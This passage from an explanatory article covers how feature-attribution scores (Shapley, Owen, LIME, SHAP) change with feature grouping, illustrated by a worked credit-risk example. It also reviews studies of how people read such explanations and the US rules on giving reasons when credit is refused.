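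One sanity check is to randomise the model's parameters. If the attribution scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the model has learned.

The checklist includes the grouping but not a second calculation with different groups. Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed report describes a credit model with 14 features, in which income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The report warns about this correlation, but a reader can't tell whether merging the two features would change the ranking.

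Sarpong and Commey also recommend that analysts comparing two methods confirm that both explain the same output for the same features, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure their approximation errors. Analysts should report a real disagreement only if these match. A grouping check changes the features, so the analyst has to keep everything else fixed.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank refuses the applicant with a 50% risk of default. Its model uses income, debt, late payments and age. Four features have only 16 subsets, so the auditor can calculate v for all of them and find every interaction term. These invented terms account for the 30 points above the average:

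| Features | Interaction term |
|---|---|
| Late payments | 9 |
| Debt | 2 |
| Age | −5 |
| Income, debt and age | 12 |
| Income, debt and late payments | 12 |

The auditor compares three partitions. The first keeps the features separate, and the second groups income and debt as "finances". The third groups the features by source, with income and age from the application form, and debt and late payments from the credit file. Owen values give each feature a score under every partition.

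| Feature | Separate | Finances grouped | Grouped by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Debt | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Late payments | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Age | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Late payments rank first in every column and account for 40% to 50% of the rise in risk. Debt always comes second and income third. But the auditor can't say whether age raised or lowered the risk, because the sign of its score depends on the partition. The auditor also can't say whether finances mattered more than late payments. Finances lead by 18 to 13 if we add up the separate scores, but trail by 14 to 15 if income and debt form a group.

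Suppose that a re-run typically moves each score by half a point. Age's change from −1 to +1 is four times as large, so noise is an unlikely explanation. But in the last column, late payments score only one point higher than debt, and noise could reverse that order. The auditor should use a larger background sample before relying on this difference. All three columns use the same 16 values of v, so each re-run can update all of them, and the auditor can count how often late payments still rank first.

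Some explainers have no re-run noise. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten TreeSHAP runs on the same input gave identical scores. An auditor can still estimate noise by retraining the model or, if the method uses a background sample, by redrawing it, as Hwang and colleagues did. Otherwise the measured noise would be zero, and even a trivial change in the scores would exceed it.

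Comparing group totals isn't enough for the sixth step, because a feature's score can change while its group's total stays the same. Grouping by source doubles age's score from −1 to −2, but the application form's total is 7 both with this grouping (9 − 2) and when its members are scored separately (8 − 1). The totals match because the two three-way interactions change the form's score by 2 points each in opposite directions.

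With many features, calculating every interaction term is impractical. But an auditor who wants to merge features i and j can treat all the others as one block, R, and calculate

v(i, j, R) − v(i, j) − v(i, R) − v(j, R) + v(i) + v(j) + v(R) − v(∅)

This calculation needs only eight values of v. For income and debt, it gives 50 − 22 − 24 − 26 + 20 + 22 + 24 − 20 = 24, the sum of the two three-way terms. A large result means that merging may matter, but merging may still matter when the result is zero, because positive and negative terms can cancel.

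### Testing a conclusion with weights of evidence

An auditor can also treat a conclusion as a hypothesis and count how often repeated runs support it. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) do this for LIME and SHAP. They run an explainer many times on one case and record the set of most important features each time. The hypothesis is that a particular set is the relevant one. This hypothesis can come from outside knowledge, the model, or the explainer's average scores.

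To calculate the weight of evidence, they give a set of k features a prior probability of 1/2ᵏ and use the share of runs that produce exactly that set as its posterior probability. If 45 of 50 runs produce a given pair, the odds rise from 1/3 to 9, a factor of 27. The weight is infinite if all 50 runs produce the pair and minus infinity if none do.

Conti and colleagues tested the hypothesis that sex and ticket class mattered most to a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. For each of 50 passengers, at least some LIME runs supported the hypothesis, and for 27 of them every run did. SHAP supported it in every run for 23 passengers and in none for the other 27. SHAP may still be right, since a feature such as age may matter more for some passengers even if sex and class matter most overall.

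A second test used artificial data with three informative features and seven that partly duplicated them. When the duplicates contained little noise, LIME's top features matched the model's ranking much better than they matched the three informative features. The model relied on the duplicates, so a faithful explanation of the model was a poor guide to the data.

The third test measured repeatability on 50 cases from each of four data sets. The table shows how many cases had the same set of important features in every run.

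| Method | Diabetes | Heart disease | Phone prices | Customer churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| SHAP | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |

SHAP is clearly more repeatable here, but every run used the same features, so the results don't show whether either method's attributions would stay the same if the features were regrouped. In the loan example, exact Owen values would give age the same sign in every run with one partition and the opposite sign in every run with another. An auditor could adapt the test by calculating a separate weight for each partition. Pooling the weights would be misleading, because the auditor chose the partitions and could change the result by adding more of one kind.

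The prior also needs care because it is the chance that all k features are relevant, whatever the others are, whereas the count includes only exact matches. With ten features, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of producing a given top three, but the prior is 1 in 8. A set of three that appeared in 5% of runs would therefore have a negative weight, even though that is six times as often as chance would predict. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that other priors are possible and that exact matching may be too strict.

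### How people read the scores

Reporting the groups helps only if readers can use the information. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners while they used weights of evidence to explain a random forest. The model sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. Seven practitioners struggled with the classes' prior probabilities. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

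All ten participants switched between scores for groups and scores for single features. Those with more machine learning experience tended to rely on single features, while those who worked with customers answered more often in terms of groups. Some experienced participants distrusted the groups because they seemed to be generated automatically, although the researchers had made them by hand. Ten people are too few to draw firm conclusions about these differences. Because people may switch between the two views, a tool that offers both with Shapley values should use Owen values for the single features. Otherwise, the single-feature scores may not add up to the group scores.

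Experiments on *evaluative AI*, in which a computer shows the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, also measure people's decisions. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels.

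| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a correct prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The error score also takes people's confidence into account. Seeing evidence for every price gave the best score and took no longer. But Le and colleagues chose houses for which the model was wrong half the time, so following it led to mistakes more often than usual. If people who rejected a wrong prediction always found the right price, and these rates stayed the same with a better model, people who saw the prediction would make more correct choices once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

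In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for every price used it more often than the others did, and they noticed when two prices had similar support. The evidence could also mislead them. For one house, all of it favoured a medium price, which everyone in this group chose, but the true price was high.

Each weight in these experiments compared one price band with the other two combined. As the three-disease example showed, such weights depend on how the outcomes are divided. Using four price bands instead of three could have changed the evidence for the same house, and the participants could not have known this.

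A later study, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), found similar overall accuracy with and without AI recommendations, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding. People who explored the evidence themselves required about as much as people without AI. Measuring accuracy alone may therefore fail to detect a change in how carefully people judge an explanation.

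### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often see conflicting explanations but have no agreed way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most counted a difference in the top features, their order or their signs as a disagreement. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, with bankruptcy counting towards refusal in the first and against it in the second. This person would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

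Almost all of the data scientists said that attribution sizes can't be compared between methods, because LIME and SHAP use different units. When only the grouping changes, the units and the total stay the same, so sizes can be compared too. One of Krishna and colleagues' measures, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the loan example, feature agreement is 100% for the top two or three features under every pair of partitions even though age changes sign, so an auditor needs more than one measure.

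Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *XALIGN* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as a clue to how the model works and develops a visual tool for comparing explanations. A grouping check fits this approach because the features whose scores change with the grouping indicate which interactions cause the disagreement.

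Two models can make the same prediction but have different feature attributions. Across 20 data sets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that 76.8% of such pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8% shared none of them. The first figure rose to 87.6% when one model used decision trees and the other was linear.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (closely related), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, one fixed ranking can't match both. An analyst can let the ranking change with the model, or leave the pair tied. Grouping the pair also removes the need to rank them, but the analyst then loses their separate scores.

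### When to test the model directly

Even a conclusion that holds under every partition may not answer the reader's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study two common uses of attributions. One is *recourse*, which here means finding out whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The other is checking whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

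Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The methods satisfy efficiency, and when a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, they score each feature as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For these two tasks, no rule that uses only the scores from such methods can guarantee better results than random guessing. The proof assumes that the features are continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, and that the model could take many different shapes, as neural networks can. The problem does not arise for linear models, or for the gradient if the question is only about a tiny change.

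Suppose two models each use a single feature, and both output 0 at its baseline value of 0 and 1 at its actual value of 1. Efficiency requires the feature's score to be 1 in both models. The first model's output rises steadily, so increasing the feature to 1.1 would raise the output to 1.1. The second model's output climbs to 1.5 when the feature is 0.75 and then falls at a rate of 2, so the same increase would lower the output to 0.8. Advice on whether to increase the feature should therefore be opposite for the two models, even though the scores are the same.

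This result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. It concerns what people can infer about a model's behaviour near a given case, and it is a worst-case guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for some polynomial models and in experiments on eight data sets.

An alternative to feature attribution is to run the model many times with the relevant changes to its input. For instance, one can check whether a watermark influences the predictions by adding or removing it and comparing the results. This takes a lot of computation when several features have to change together, but it can test for influence without dividing credit among the features.

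The loan example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose v is the marginal version, so the auditor can replace one of the applicant's values with other people's and average the results.

| Feature replaced | Average risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Debt | 24% |
| Income | 26% |
| Late payments | 29% |
| Age | 43% |

Late payments had the highest score under every partition, but replacing debt lowers the risk most, because debt is involved in both large interactions. Age scored close to zero, yet replacing it lowers the risk by 7 points. These reductions are leave-one-out scores, so they don't depend on how the other features are grouped. To advise the applicant, though, the lender should test specific changes she could make, such as paying off a third of her debt.

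### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders face both problems when they explain why they refused credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific reasons, which must be the principal ones. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", as the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quotes the rule in *Circular 2023-03* (2023).

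The CFPB has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty comes from the regulation itself. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 documents, including *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), which dealt with complex algorithms. It has also archived the 2023 circular. A new version of Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal: the end of liability for disparate impact, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes.

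*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the agency issued a circular in May 2026 confirming that the duty applies to machine-learning models. The column is a secondhand account, and Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools, so lenders should check the circular itself before relying on the column's details.

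The rule's wording limits which groups make sense, though it doesn't prescribe Shapley values or any particular partition. "Late payments" and "debt" are more useful than "finances", which is probably too vague to be a specific reason. If the model uses exact age, an explanation calculated from age bands may not accurately describe what the lender scored. According to official commentary quoted by the CFPB, a lender doesn't satisfy the duty to explain a refusal by listing the main factors behind the applicant's credit score. A lender therefore can't just break one input into its parts and present those as the reasons for its own decision.

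In the example, a notice listing late payments, debt and income would be the same under all three partitions. But the agency also wants notices to help people improve their credit, and the order of the list could lead the applicant to concentrate on late payments when reducing her debt would help more. An auditor investigating age discrimination would be concerned that the notice omits age, even though replacing it lowers the risk from 50% to 43%.
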